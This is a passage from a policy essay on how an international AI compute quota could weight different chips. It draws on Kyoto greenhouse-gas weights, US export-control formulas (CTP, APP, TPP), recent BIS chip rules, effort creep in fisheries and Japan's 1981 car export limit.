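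The program could give up that kind of additivity because its results are used mainly for comparison. But a government under a compute quota would have to divide its allowance among its laboratories, and under GEKS their separately calculated shares would not sum to the national figure. Under both methods, a third country's data can also change the comparison between two others, so a state's position relative to a rival could change because another state had joined the treaty.

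### Fixed weights, revised on a schedule

Climate negotiators faced a similar choice and chose a measure whose parts add up. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited several greenhouse gases together by converting each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over 100 years. In the first commitment period, 2008 to 2012, a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Anyone could add up emissions across gases, factories and countries, and governments could trade allowances that covered the same amount of emissions for the buyer as for the seller.

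As scientists improved their estimates of methane's effect, the protocol let governments revise the weights, but only for commitment periods adopted after the revision. Methane's weight rose from 21 to 25 for the second period and is 28 in reporting under the Paris Agreement. The total for a country that emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 10 of methane therefore rose from 310 tonnes to 350 and then 380, although its emissions hadn't changed. Kyoto reduced the effect of these changes by setting most limits as a percentage of past emissions, which governments recalculated with the new weights.

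The weights also depend on a political choice of time horizon. Methane would count about three times as much if its warming effect were measured over 20 years instead of 100. Governments agreed on 100 years and kept to it, which has probably been more useful to them than a better formula that they had to renegotiate every year.

A compute quota could do the same by fixing the weight of each type of chip for, say, three years. H100-equivalents already work this way, with speed as the weight. The drawback would be greater than for gases, because methane does not change while the relative usefulness of chips does. Suppose the treaty counts each new chip as two old ones, the year-1 price ratio. In year 2 State A holds 60 old chips and 40 new ones, or 140 units. It could replace the old chips with 30 new ones and still report 140 units. Measured at the year-2 ratio of 3.2, its stock would have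 grown by 19 percent.

Resetting the weights would then cause a jump. At a ratio of 2, the two states hold 140 and 200 units, and at 3.2 they hold 188 and 308. Even if the treaty raised the joint cap from 340 to 496 to match, State B's old share would be only 292 units, so State B would have to switch off six new chips or negotiate a larger share. Shorter periods make each jump smaller but require more frequent negotiations. The United Nations judges that for national accounts, the growing irrelevance of old weights significantly outweighs the benefit of figures that add up. For a quota, I expect figures that add up to matter more, at least for periods of a few years, because a limit is hard to enforce if nobody can divide it.

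Products that appear mid-period are a greater danger. Kyoto did not cover nitrogen trifluoride, a gas used in making chips and flat screens, until the second commitment period, but the omission did little harm because emissions were small. A quota that ignored new chips until the next revision would leave out the most capable ones. The quota would need a rule giving every new chip a provisional weight on the day it went on sale.

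## Export-control formulas for computing power, from 1991 to 2026

If a treaty gives every new chip a weight on the day it goes on sale, someone has to calculate that weight from the chip's specifications rather than wait for market prices to show what the chip is worth. Export-control officials have used specifications this way since 1991. They needed a common unit for computers of very different designs so that exporters could tell which machines required a license, and they wrote a formula instead of estimating one from prices.

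### Millions of theoretical operations

From August 1991 to April 2006, the US Commerce Department rated computers by their Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP counted floating-point arithmetic, integer arithmetic and simple logical operations, so the department could use it to rate machines built for almost any purpose.

It also allowed for precision. A computer stores each number as a string of binary digits, or bits, and an operation on 64-bit numbers is more precise than one on 16-bit numbers. The formula multiplied a processor's speed by a factor that depended on the word length, the number of bits in each number:

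*L* = 1/3 + (word length)/96

The factor was 1 for 64-bit operations, 2/3 for 32-bit operations and 1/2 for 16-bit operations. A processor that performed 200 million 16-bit operations per second therefore got the same rating as one that performed 100 million 64-bit operations per second. To rate a machine with several processors, the exporter added their ratings, discounting each one after the first.

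In his May 1991 column *If you like pointless exercises*, Gordon Bell, chief scientist at the manufacturer Stardent Computer, called the proposed formula "a bureaucrat's delight". He argued that no machine could deliver its CTP, because a theoretical operation had no physical meaning. He said the existing measure, the processor data rate, was at least close to the peak speed that makers advertised, and engineers could verify it by experiment. He also objected that a machine that performed logical operations quickly on 16-bit data could get the same rating as a computer built for 64-bit arithmetic, which would bring more companies under the controls.

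Bell wanted the department to use one or two standard benchmarks instead, chosen to match what it was trying to control, such as weapons calculations or code-breaking. Benchmark scores can capture quality that chip characteristics miss, as they did for Intel's processors, but they also depend on software. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), notes that better compilers and tuning can double an application's speed on the same hardware. BIS, which runs the department's export controls, wanted a single number that exporters could easily calculate, that did not depend on software and that the government could audit. An inspector enforcing a compute quota would probably want a measure with the same properties.

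Bell also suggested asking suppliers to propose a metric that changed over time. The CTP formula stayed the same, so the government had to keep changing the threshold.

### Thresholds that followed the market

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace these changes in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. At first, a single threshold applied to exports in general. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, initially had a lower threshold for military buyers than for civilian ones.

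| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

From 1999 on, the dates are announcement dates. Between 1996 and 2002 the threshold for a civilian buyer in China rose 27-fold, or about 73 percent a year. In December 2003 the government raised its general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Computers below the new level needed a license only for embargoed and sanctioned destinations.

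These increases mostly followed the computers on sale. The 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's Itanium processor. A popular server with 32 of these processors was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, which became the new threshold. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

The alternative was to work out how much computing power dangerous applications needed. A 1995 Stanford study tried this for the Departments of Commerce and Defense. According to GAO (1998), the study found that some important national security applications needed about 7,000 MTOPS and others needed 10,000 or more. It also concluded that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become increasingly ineffective.

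The two approaches diverge as computers get cheaper. A weapons calculation needs no more operations in 2002 than in 1996, but by 2002 an ordinary machine may be able to perform it. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an often-told story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The government raised its threshold above that level in 1994, although such a machine was just as useful for designing fighters as before. GAO later complained that officials had based their decisions on the availability of computing power instead of assessing national security risks. Neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

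A treaty body could face the same pressure. If chips became so common that nobody could track small clusters, the body might have to raise its threshold even though those clusters had become more dangerous.

Procedural delays and oversights also made the thresholds lag. Under a defense law for fiscal year 1998, the President had to justify certain increases to Congress and then wait six months, which Congress later shortened to 60 days. At the pace of the increases between 1996 and 2002, a threshold that was right when the President proposed it would be about a quarter too low after six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) admitted that it had repeatedly overlooked a related level of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in its regulations while raising the main control level several times.

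By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had all recommended abandoning MTOPS. GAO pointed out that the measure left out how quickly a machine could retrieve data from memory and how its processors were connected. CSIS thought that no single parameter could adequately measure a system, because buyers could link ordinary computers into powerful clusters. Supporters of MTOPS answered that an imperfect measure was better than none, and that keeping it gave companies some stability.

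### Adjusted Peak Performance

The government replaced CTP with a new formula in April 2006. CTP's credit for short words, which Bell had criticized in 1991, had become a serious fault. Makers of inexpensive processors had added circuits for sound and video that performed many short operations at once, so CTP overstated the scientific capability of some machines by up to a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security was also concerned that CTP did not distinguish well between systems built from these processors and vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The Bureau considered vector machines more important for national security. CTP had also become difficult to calculate. The calculation sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts could disagree about the value.

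The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is a weighted sum:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

*R* is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT).

Computers rarely reach their peak speed on real work, and the weights adjust for this. Vector machines came closest on the widest range of applications. Officials chose 0.9 for vector machines after analyzing applications and results from Linpack, a benchmark that times the solution of large systems of equations. The efficiency of other machines varied widely, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes their weight of 0.3 as a rough approximation of their performance relative to vector machines on a representative range of applications.

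Bell had wanted regulators to test machines with benchmarks. Here officials used benchmarks once, to choose two constants, and exporters could then rate most machines from published specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives two examples from Cray:

| System | Peak rate per processor (billions per second) | Weight | APP of 1,024 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1E, vector processors | 18 | 0.9 | 16.6 WT |
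| XT3, AMD Opteron processors | 5.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 WT |

The X1E's vector processor had about 3.5 times the peak speed of the Opteron but counted for more than ten times as much toward the export threshold of 0.75 WT. A buyer therefore needed a license for 47 X1E processors or 481 Opterons.

A classification with only two weights creates a sharp boundary. To count as a vector processor, a chip needed at least two vector units and eight vector registers, each holding at least 64 numbers. An otherwise identical chip whose registers held 63 numbers would have counted for a third as much. A quota with such a boundary would give chip makers a strong incentive to design products just below it.

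APP also treated identical processors differently depending on the network that connected them. Cray's XT3 used a proprietary network, so the exporter added up all its processors, and a system with 4,096 Opterons had an APP of 6.39 WT. If ordinary Ethernet connected groups of four Opterons of the same speed, the exporter counted only the fastest group, so the whole cluster had an APP of 0.00624 WT, about a thousandth of the XT3's. This made some sense for export controls, because anyone could buy the parts for an Ethernet cluster, and officials had set the threshold partly in response to such clusters in China. A quota on AI compute with the same exception would hardly limit anything.

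BIS also had to convert its minor thresholds from the old unit to the new one. It found a chip whose CTP equaled the old threshold, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. For example, a threshold of 6 MTOPS, close to the rating of Intel's 386 processor, became 0.00001 WT. Price statisticians similarly join an old index to a new one at a point where they have both. But APP ranked computers differently from CTP, so the converted threshold depended on which chip BIS chose. A chip with the same CTP but faster 64-bit arithmetic would have given a higher threshold.

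Other thresholds relied on forecasts. The 0.04 WT limit for certain software and technology came from manufacturers' projections of which chips would be in production by the end of 2007, with a 4-gigahertz Itanium as the example. Clock speeds had already stopped rising, and Intel never sold an Itanium that fast.

Still, many governments agreed on a new unit. A committee of industry and government representatives developed the APP formula, and in 2005 the United States and Japan proposed it to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates controls on arms and related technology. The members accepted it unanimously that December. This is an encouraging precedent for a shared compute unit, though the members were not limiting their own computers, and each still decided for itself which exports to license.

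### Total processing performance

APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, but AI systems mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A chip that could do only 16-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero, however good it was at training models, so the United States needed another measure to restrict AI chips.

The United States now uses total processing performance (TPP), which it adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule intended to restrict China's access to advanced computing. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so its TPP is the same at either bit length.

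Under CTP, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed would have raised a chip's rating by two-thirds, because the word-length factor is 0.5 for 16 bits and about 0.42 for 8 bits. TPP removes the advantage of quoting a speed at lower precision, but it assumes that an 8-bit operation is worth exactly half as much as a 16-bit one. If developers learn to train models with 8-bit arithmetic without losing quality, an H100 will do twice as much useful work while its TPP stays the same.

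The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

The density test deals with designs that split a powerful chip into smaller ones. If a maker divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the first threshold, but its density would still be about 19, so the controls would cover it. A maker could lower the density by adding idle silicon, but would have to pay for the extra area. A quota on total TPP would not need this test, because the four smaller chips together would use as much of the quota as the original.

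Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,800 gives its computing power in H100-equivalents. The treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead bases its H100-equivalent on 16-bit speed. Both definitions count an H100 as one, but they can give different results for newer chips.

### National allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the closest the United States came to a compute quota. It would have allocated 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027 to each country that was neither a close American ally nor under an arms embargo. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, says the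 rule aimed to preserve American leadership in AI while keeping advanced technology from malicious actors.

CSIS converted the allocation into chips:

| Chip | Number per country | Implied TPP per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,900 | 15,800 |
| B200 | 22,000 | 35,900 |
| GB300 | 13,200 | 59,800 |

The B200 and GB300 are newer Nvidia chips with a higher TPP than the H100, so each uses up more of the allocation and a country could buy fewer of them. A country that bought only GB300s would get about a quarter as many chips as one that bought only H100s, with the same total TPP. If the allocation had been 49,900 chips of any kind, a country could have obtained 3.8 times as much TPP by choosing GB300s over H100s.

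Allocations with the same total TPP can differ in usefulness. The GB300's TPP of 60,000 seems to be based on 4-bit arithmetic, since the chip can perform about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and 15,000 × 4 is 60,000. Its 16-bit speed is about 2,500 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of only 40,000, but the rule uses the highest figure. A GB300 therefore counts as 3.8 H100s by TPP but is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. A country training models in 16-bit arithmetic would get a third less performance from its GB300 allocation than the TPP suggests, whereas a country that could use 4-bit arithmetic would get the full performance.

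The rule also did not adjust for algorithmic progress. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a country could do about nine times as much with the same allocation at the start of 2027 as at the start of 2025. The drafters might have accepted this, because they were limiting exports over three years and did not need to hold capability constant for decades.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) also describes an exception to the rule for small amounts of compute, which allowed shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s, to a single recipient. These shipments did not count against the national allocation, so thirty eligible recipients in one country could together have imported 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country's allocation for all three years.

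The allocations were never tested in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. That document confirms that the government had never enforced the rule.

### The H200 rule and a relative cap

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review of applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials consider each application case by case instead of presuming denial. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

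The H200 shows why TPP alone is not enough. It has the same peak speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but about 43 percent more memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters particularly for running finished models, which often requires moving a lot of data per operation. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, had about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth.

Because a chip must meet both limits, BIS did not have to decide how much bandwidth is worth a given amount of speed, or estimate that trade-off from prices that also reflect markups. But separate limits only determine whether a chip qualifies. A quota on a country's total stock of different chips would need either a single combined measure or a separate cap on each characteristic.

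The rule also limits the volume of exports. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the TPP of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application. Every unit of a given product has the same TPP, which therefore cancels out:

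*q*(China) × TPP ≤ 0.5 × *q*(US) × TPP

If American customers have received 600,000 units of a chip, up to 300,000 may go to China and Macau, whatever TPP the chip has.

The cap on exports of each chip grows with American purchases of that chip. It therefore resembles a matched-model index, and BIS does not need to estimate how much better one chip is than another. BIS also does not have to guess three years ahead, as the drafters of the Diffusion Rule did. If American customers stop buying an old chip, the cap on its exports stops growing.

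The cap also has the weakness of a matched-model index, because it cannot compare products sold in only one of the two countries, such as the newest American chips or chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but limiting China to half as many of each qualifying American chip does not limit it to half as much total computing power.

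A relative cap is also a poor way to limit absolute AI capability. If American purchases double, Chinese purchases can double as well. Two governments that agreed only on a ratio between their stocks of compute could both expand without limit. A ratio suits governments that care mainly about their relative position, but to slow AI development they still need an absolute limit on at least one of them.

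The exporter supplies the data for this cap and has an interest in reporting high American sales. BIS can check the figures, and it requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the chips' specifications before export. The laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch. It must have no ownership or financial stake in any party to the transaction, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time. An international body could use similar tests to verify the weights in a quota, though other governments might not accept a rule that every laboratory be in the United States.

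### What counts as significant compute

Export controls on chips leave a gap if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country, which American policy long allowed. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not itself subject to export controls. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

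The rule BIS issued in November 2026 narrows this gap. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or 200 GB300s.

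The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their work over a network so that they function as a whole. APP left most of an Ethernet cluster out of the calculation, but the new rule counts compute in separate buildings if operators use the buildings together. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the compute that serves the affected customers. Because the threshold depends on how data centers are linked, operators have a reason to reorganize their networks, just as buyers had a reason to use ordinary Ethernet under APP.

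TPP measures speed, so the 12 million figure does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. Under the assumptions in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty draft, 760 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks and one of 10^25 FLOP in about five months. To limit the amount of computation, a government would need records of use so that it could multiply the chips' peak speed by the time they ran and by the share of peak speed they achieved.

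The rule also considers what the chips are for. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Two identical clusters may therefore face different rules, so inspectors need to know what each one is running. The license requirement also applies if a customer later switches an exempt cluster to training a general-purpose model, but nobody can detect that switch from the TPP.

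Crossing the threshold triggers a license requirement, and officials review applications case by case. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of combining data centers. If newer chips keep increasing TPP as much as the GB300 did, an ordinary customer will reach 12 million TPP with fewer and fewer chips. The industry would then have the same reason to ask for a higher threshold that computer makers had in the 1990s.

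## Limits on fishing effort and on Japanese car exports

Export-control officials raised their thresholds as computers improved. Fishery managers who limit fishing time need to lower their limits as technology improves, because better boats and equipment catch more fish per day and a fixed number of days gradually stops protecting the stock. A compute quota would be more like the fishing limit. It might also have an effect like Japan's limit on car exports to the United States, which began in 1981 and led Japanese makers to ship better cars.

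### Days at sea

The simplest unit of fishing effort is the vessel-day, one day of fishing by one vessel. Kilowatt-days multiply the days fished by the vessel's engine power, so a 500-kilowatt boat that fishes for 200 days uses 100,000 kilowatt-days. Like the H100-equivalent, the kilowatt-day adjusts for one characteristic and ignores the rest.

Fishery scientists relate effort to catch with a simple equation:

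*C* = *qED*

*C* is the catch, *E* is the effort, and *D* is the density of fish on the fishing grounds. The remaining term, *q*, is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, describes how better equipment and greater skill raise *q* over time, which scientists call effort creep. (CPUE is catch per unit of effort.)

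The amount of creep depends on the unit used to measure fishing effort. A crew that casts its net more often catches more per vessel-day but not necessarily more per cast. *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity* reports that French tuna vessels in the Indian Ocean have increased their effort by fishing more often around floating objects, and warns that technical change can undermine limits on fleets.

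### How fast fishing power rises

Eigaard, Marchal and colleagues (2014), in *Technological Development and Fisheries Management*, reviewed the effects of new electronics, nets, engines, deck equipment and methods of handling the catch. They estimated that catchability rises by an average of 3.2 percent a year. At that rate, 1,000 vessel-days after ten years would put as much pressure on the fish stock as 1,370 did at the start. To keep fishing pressure constant, a manager would have to cut the limit from 1,000 days to about 730.

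For a 2019 article, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly collected 51 estimates of how fast technology increases boats' fishing power. Most were between 2 and 4 percent a year. The data covered Canada, Australia, Mexico and other countries from 1860 to 2011, according to The Ubyssey's *'Technological creep' in fishing technology presents resource management challenge*. Palomares told the University of British Columbia that a fleet of ten boats would have the fishing power of twenty a generation later.

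Palomares and Pauly also found that longer studies gave lower rates:

annual creep (%) = 13.8 × (years studied)^−0.511

The formula gives a rate of 4.3 percent for a ten-year study and 1.3 percent for a hundred-year one. One possible explanation is that researchers tend to publish short studies when an effective new device has just arrived, which would make the short-run figures too high. Hoyle cites another, that long studies miss equipment added to existing boats and the knowledge that crews accumulate, which would make the long-run figures too low. Both explanations are plausible, and someone choosing a rate for a binding limit would have to decide between them.

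The average also hides differences between fleets. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* puts creep at 1.4 percent a year for industrial fleets and 5 percent for small-scale ones.

All these rates are very low compared with those in AI. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, AI developers gain as much efficiency in one year as fishing fleets do in 35 years at Eigaard's rate. A fishery can survive several years of argument about the right adjustment, but a compute quota would probably become ineffective in that time.

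### A hedonic regression for boats

To estimate fishing power, scientists often use a regression that closely resembles a hedonic one, with catch per day in place of price and a boat's equipment in place of a computer's speed and memory:

ln(catch per day) = *a* + *b* × (boat's characteristics) + *d*ₜ

In the Australian northern prawn fishery, such an analysis found that boats with satellite navigation caught 4 percent more than boats without it. Adding a plotter, which displays the boat's track, raised the advantage to 7 percent in the skipper's first year of using it, 9 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. So fishing power kept rising even when the equipment stayed the same.

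Here the time effect, *d*ₜ, measures the abundance of fish at constant fishing power instead of price at constant quality. Suppose the average catch per day rises by 10 percent while the time effect implies that the abundance of fish has fallen by 5 percent. Better boats must then have raised catches by about 16 percent, since 1.10 / 0.95 is about 1.16.

Any improvement missing from the list of characteristics is included in the time effect and looks like an increase in fish. Unmeasured quality similarly looks like a price increase in a price index. Marchal, Andersen and colleagues found in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* that crew size, the number of winches and other details usually left out of effort records may have a substantial effect on the catches of European fleets. If every boat adopts a device at about the same time, a regression cannot separate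 its effect from a change in the number of fish.

Where equipment records are missing, scientists can give each vessel its own constant in the regression and see how much the abundance trend changes. For Japanese longliners in the waters of Pacific island countries between 1980 and 1998, this method suggested that vessel turnover raised catchability by about 0.7 percent a year for bigeye tuna and 0.8 percent for yellowfin. These figures are probably too low because the method misses upgrades to existing boats, such as new sonar. Like a matched-model index, it compares each boat with itself over time and assumes the boat hasn't changed.

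### A vessel-day limit with a clause on creep

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), a group of Pacific island countries, limit tuna fishing in their waters through the Vessel Day Scheme. The scheme covers purse seiners, vessels that encircle a school of fish with a large net. Each year, PNA sets a total number of days and gives each country a share. The countries can trade days with one another, and they sell them to fishing companies.

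The scheme's text requires an annual briefing on "any observed or potential increase in average effective fishing effort" per day since the scheme began, but it does not fix a rate of creep or require an automatic cut. The latest evidence for the western and central Pacific comes from *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026). It points out that the limit on days creates an incentive to catch more per day, and that managers may need to reduce the number of days if catches per day rise.

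So far the evidence has not clearly supported cutting the limit. Since 2008 crews in PNA waters have set their nets slightly less than once per fishing day on average, and the catch per set shows no long-term trend. The clear increase came earlier, between 1990 and about 2007, when fleets adopted drifting rafts that attract tuna and carry satellite tracking buoys. The limit stayed at 44,033 days from 2019 through 2021. The calculation published by PNA (2020) starts with estimated effort in 2010 and includes a "length adjustment factor" of 0.00 percent.

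A flat catch rate can hide improvements in the boats, because better technology could be offsetting a decline in fish. Hamer and Teears therefore compared the daily catch of skipjack, the main species, with estimates of the skipjack stock. This measure of fishing power rose by about 2 percent a year when they used the 2022 stock assessment, but the increase disappeared in PNA waters when they used the 2025 assessment. The boats' records had changed much less than the scientists' estimate of how many fish there had been.

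This matters because 2 percent a year compounds to 37 percent between 2008 and 2024. Stock assessments also often rely on catch rates, so unnoticed creep can make fish look more abundant and so remain unnoticed. Hoyle thinks an assumption of zero creep is rarely plausible. I read the Pacific results as evidence against a large increase in fishing power since 2008, but not against a slow one.

Counting fishing days has also caused problems. Effort includes time spent searching for fish but not time spent only traveling. From about 2010, crews apparently recorded more and more of their searching as travel, which made logbook totals too low. Scientists now estimate fishing days from satellite records of each vessel's position and speed. A compute quota that exempted certain uses would give operators a similar reason to relabel their work, and inspectors would need records that operators could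 not easily rewrite.

A government can also try to stop boats from improving. Hoyle cites a history of Dutch herring fishing from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century that found almost no innovation in more than 300 years, because the law prevented technical change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty takes the same approach by restricting research into better algorithms. But this research is harder to detect than new fishing gear, which is visible on a boat, because a researcher can develop an algorithm without any unusual equipment.

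### Fewer cars, better cars

In early 1981 a bill to limit Japanese car imports to 1.6 million a year was gaining support in Congress. On May 1, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a "voluntary" limit, which reduced exports from 1.82 million cars to 1.68 million for the year beginning in April 1981 (McElroy, Creamer and Workman, *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, 1985). The ministry kept that limit for two more years and then raised it to 1.85 million. It allotted each company a number of cars, so a luxury sedan counted the same as a small hatchback. Jeep-type vehicles had a separate limit.

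The mix of cars changed quickly. These are the shares of American sales by Toyota, Nissan, Honda and Mazda:

| Type of car | 1980 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Subcompact | 66.8% | 48.4% |
| Compact | 20.9% | 33.4% |
| Luxury and sports | 12.3% | 18.2% |

McElroy and colleagues attribute the change in the Japanese mix mainly to the export limit, although gasoline was getting cheaper and buyers of American cars were also moving to larger models. A comparison with trucks supports them. Japanese compact trucks faced a 25 percent tariff instead of a quota, and Feenstra's *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (1988) found substantial upgrading in cars but no clear change in the quality of trucks.

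A quota encourages makers to improve their cars because a permit adds the same amount to the cost of each car, whatever its quality. Suppose a car costs $5,000 to make and a better engine adds $400, or 8 percent. Without a quota, a maker fits the engine only if it makes the car at least 8 percent more valuable to buyers. If each car also needs a permit worth $1,000, the car's full cost is $6,000 and the engine adds only 6.7 percent, so an engine that makes the car 7 percent more valuable becomes worth fitting. A percentage tariff does not have this effect, because it raises the cost of the car and the engine in the same proportion.

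Japanese makers could also avoid the limit by assembling cars in the United States, since those cars did not count as exports. Honda invested about $500 million in American production. By 1990, imports from Japan and cars built by Japanese makers in the United States together made up more than a quarter of American sales, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2007).

### How much of the price rise was quality

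Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, used a hedonic regression to separate better cars from more expensive ones:

*p* = *s*ₜ + exp(*a*ₜ + *b* × characteristics)

The characteristics were weight, width, height, horsepower, transmission type, and whether power steering and air conditioning were standard. The term *s*ₜ is the quota premium, the dollar amount the limit added to the price of every car in year *t*. The term *a*ₜ covers price changes that would have happened without the limit. The two were hard to separate using car prices alone, so Feenstra estimated them together with the prices of trucks, which had no quota premium.

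| Year | Price index | Quality index | Price at constant quality | Quota premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1981 | 119.8 | 107.4 | 111.5 | $434 |
| 1982 | 129.1 | 112.8 | 114.5 | $707 |
| 1983 | 131.6 | 117.4 | 112.1 | $1,085 |
| 1984 | 138.8 | 121.3 | 114.4 | $1,096 |
| 1985 | 149.0 | 125.8 | 118.4 | $256 |

Prices rose by 49 percent over the five years and quality by about 25 percent, which leaves an increase of 18 percent at constant quality. Roughly half of the price rise was therefore due to better cars. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Prices of Japanese Car Imports*, divides the average increase of $2,900 into $1,650 for quality, $1,100 for the quota premium and $150 that would have occurred under free trade.

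The quality part of this split looks sounder than the rest. The $1,100 is close to Feenstra's estimate for 1984, but the estimate for 1985 was only $256, with a standard error of $492. That estimate is too imprecise to show how much of the 1985 price was due to the quota.

Feenstra also found that buyers valued the added features at less than the regression's coefficients implied, by about 7 percent in 1981 and 14 percent in 1984. Makers added features that would not have been worth their cost without the quota. This caused a loss of about $500 per car in 1985, nearly a third of the upgrading's value.

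A quota can distort the market prices used to set its weights. Suppose an old chip costs $10,000 and a chip twice as fast costs $20,000. A government then limits the number of chips and gives the permits to sellers, as Japan did with cars. If each permit is worth $10,000, the prices rise to $20,000 and $30,000. An analyst who ignored the permits would count the faster chip as one and a half old ones instead of two, although neither chip had changed. The quota's drafters would need prices from before the quota, or a measure of performance that does not depend on prices.

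### What would happen under a compute quota

Fishers and Japanese carmakers both had a reason to improve whatever their limits didn't count. A quota in FLOP would give AI developers a similar reason to seek better algorithms, better data and more skilled researchers, since none of these use up the allowance.

The quota could therefore speed up the progress it has to adjust for. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and a new method would halve the computation it needs, saving $50 million. If the permits for the original run are worth another $100 million, the method saves $100 million in total, so a developer can justify spending twice as much to find it. But testing new methods takes compute, and a tight quota would leave less for experiments. Either way, a rate of algorithmic progress measured before the quota may be wrong once the quota is in force. The response may be quick, since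 the quality index rose by more than 7 percent in the first year of the car limit.

If limits on vessel-days stop working, fishery managers can limit the catch itself, because officials can weigh fish at the dock. Managers may struggle to estimate how many fish remain in the sea, but a tonne of tuna is the same quantity in 2026 as it was in 1990. A treaty body would lack this option because inspectors have to infer an AI model's capability from tests, and the result depends on which tasks they choose. A test that separates weak models from strong ones this year may be too easy for all models in a few years, and inspectors would then have to work out how scores on its replacement compare with the old scores.

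## Quality-adjusted price indexes for AI services

Economists have begun using such tests to adjust the prices of AI services for quality. A business that builds on an AI model usually pays a posted price per million tokens, the word fragments that the model takes in and produces. So far, estimates of the annual fall in quality-adjusted prices range from about 40 to 97 percent, depending on the method, while a matched-model index shows a fall of only 7 percent.

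### From test scores to a capability scale

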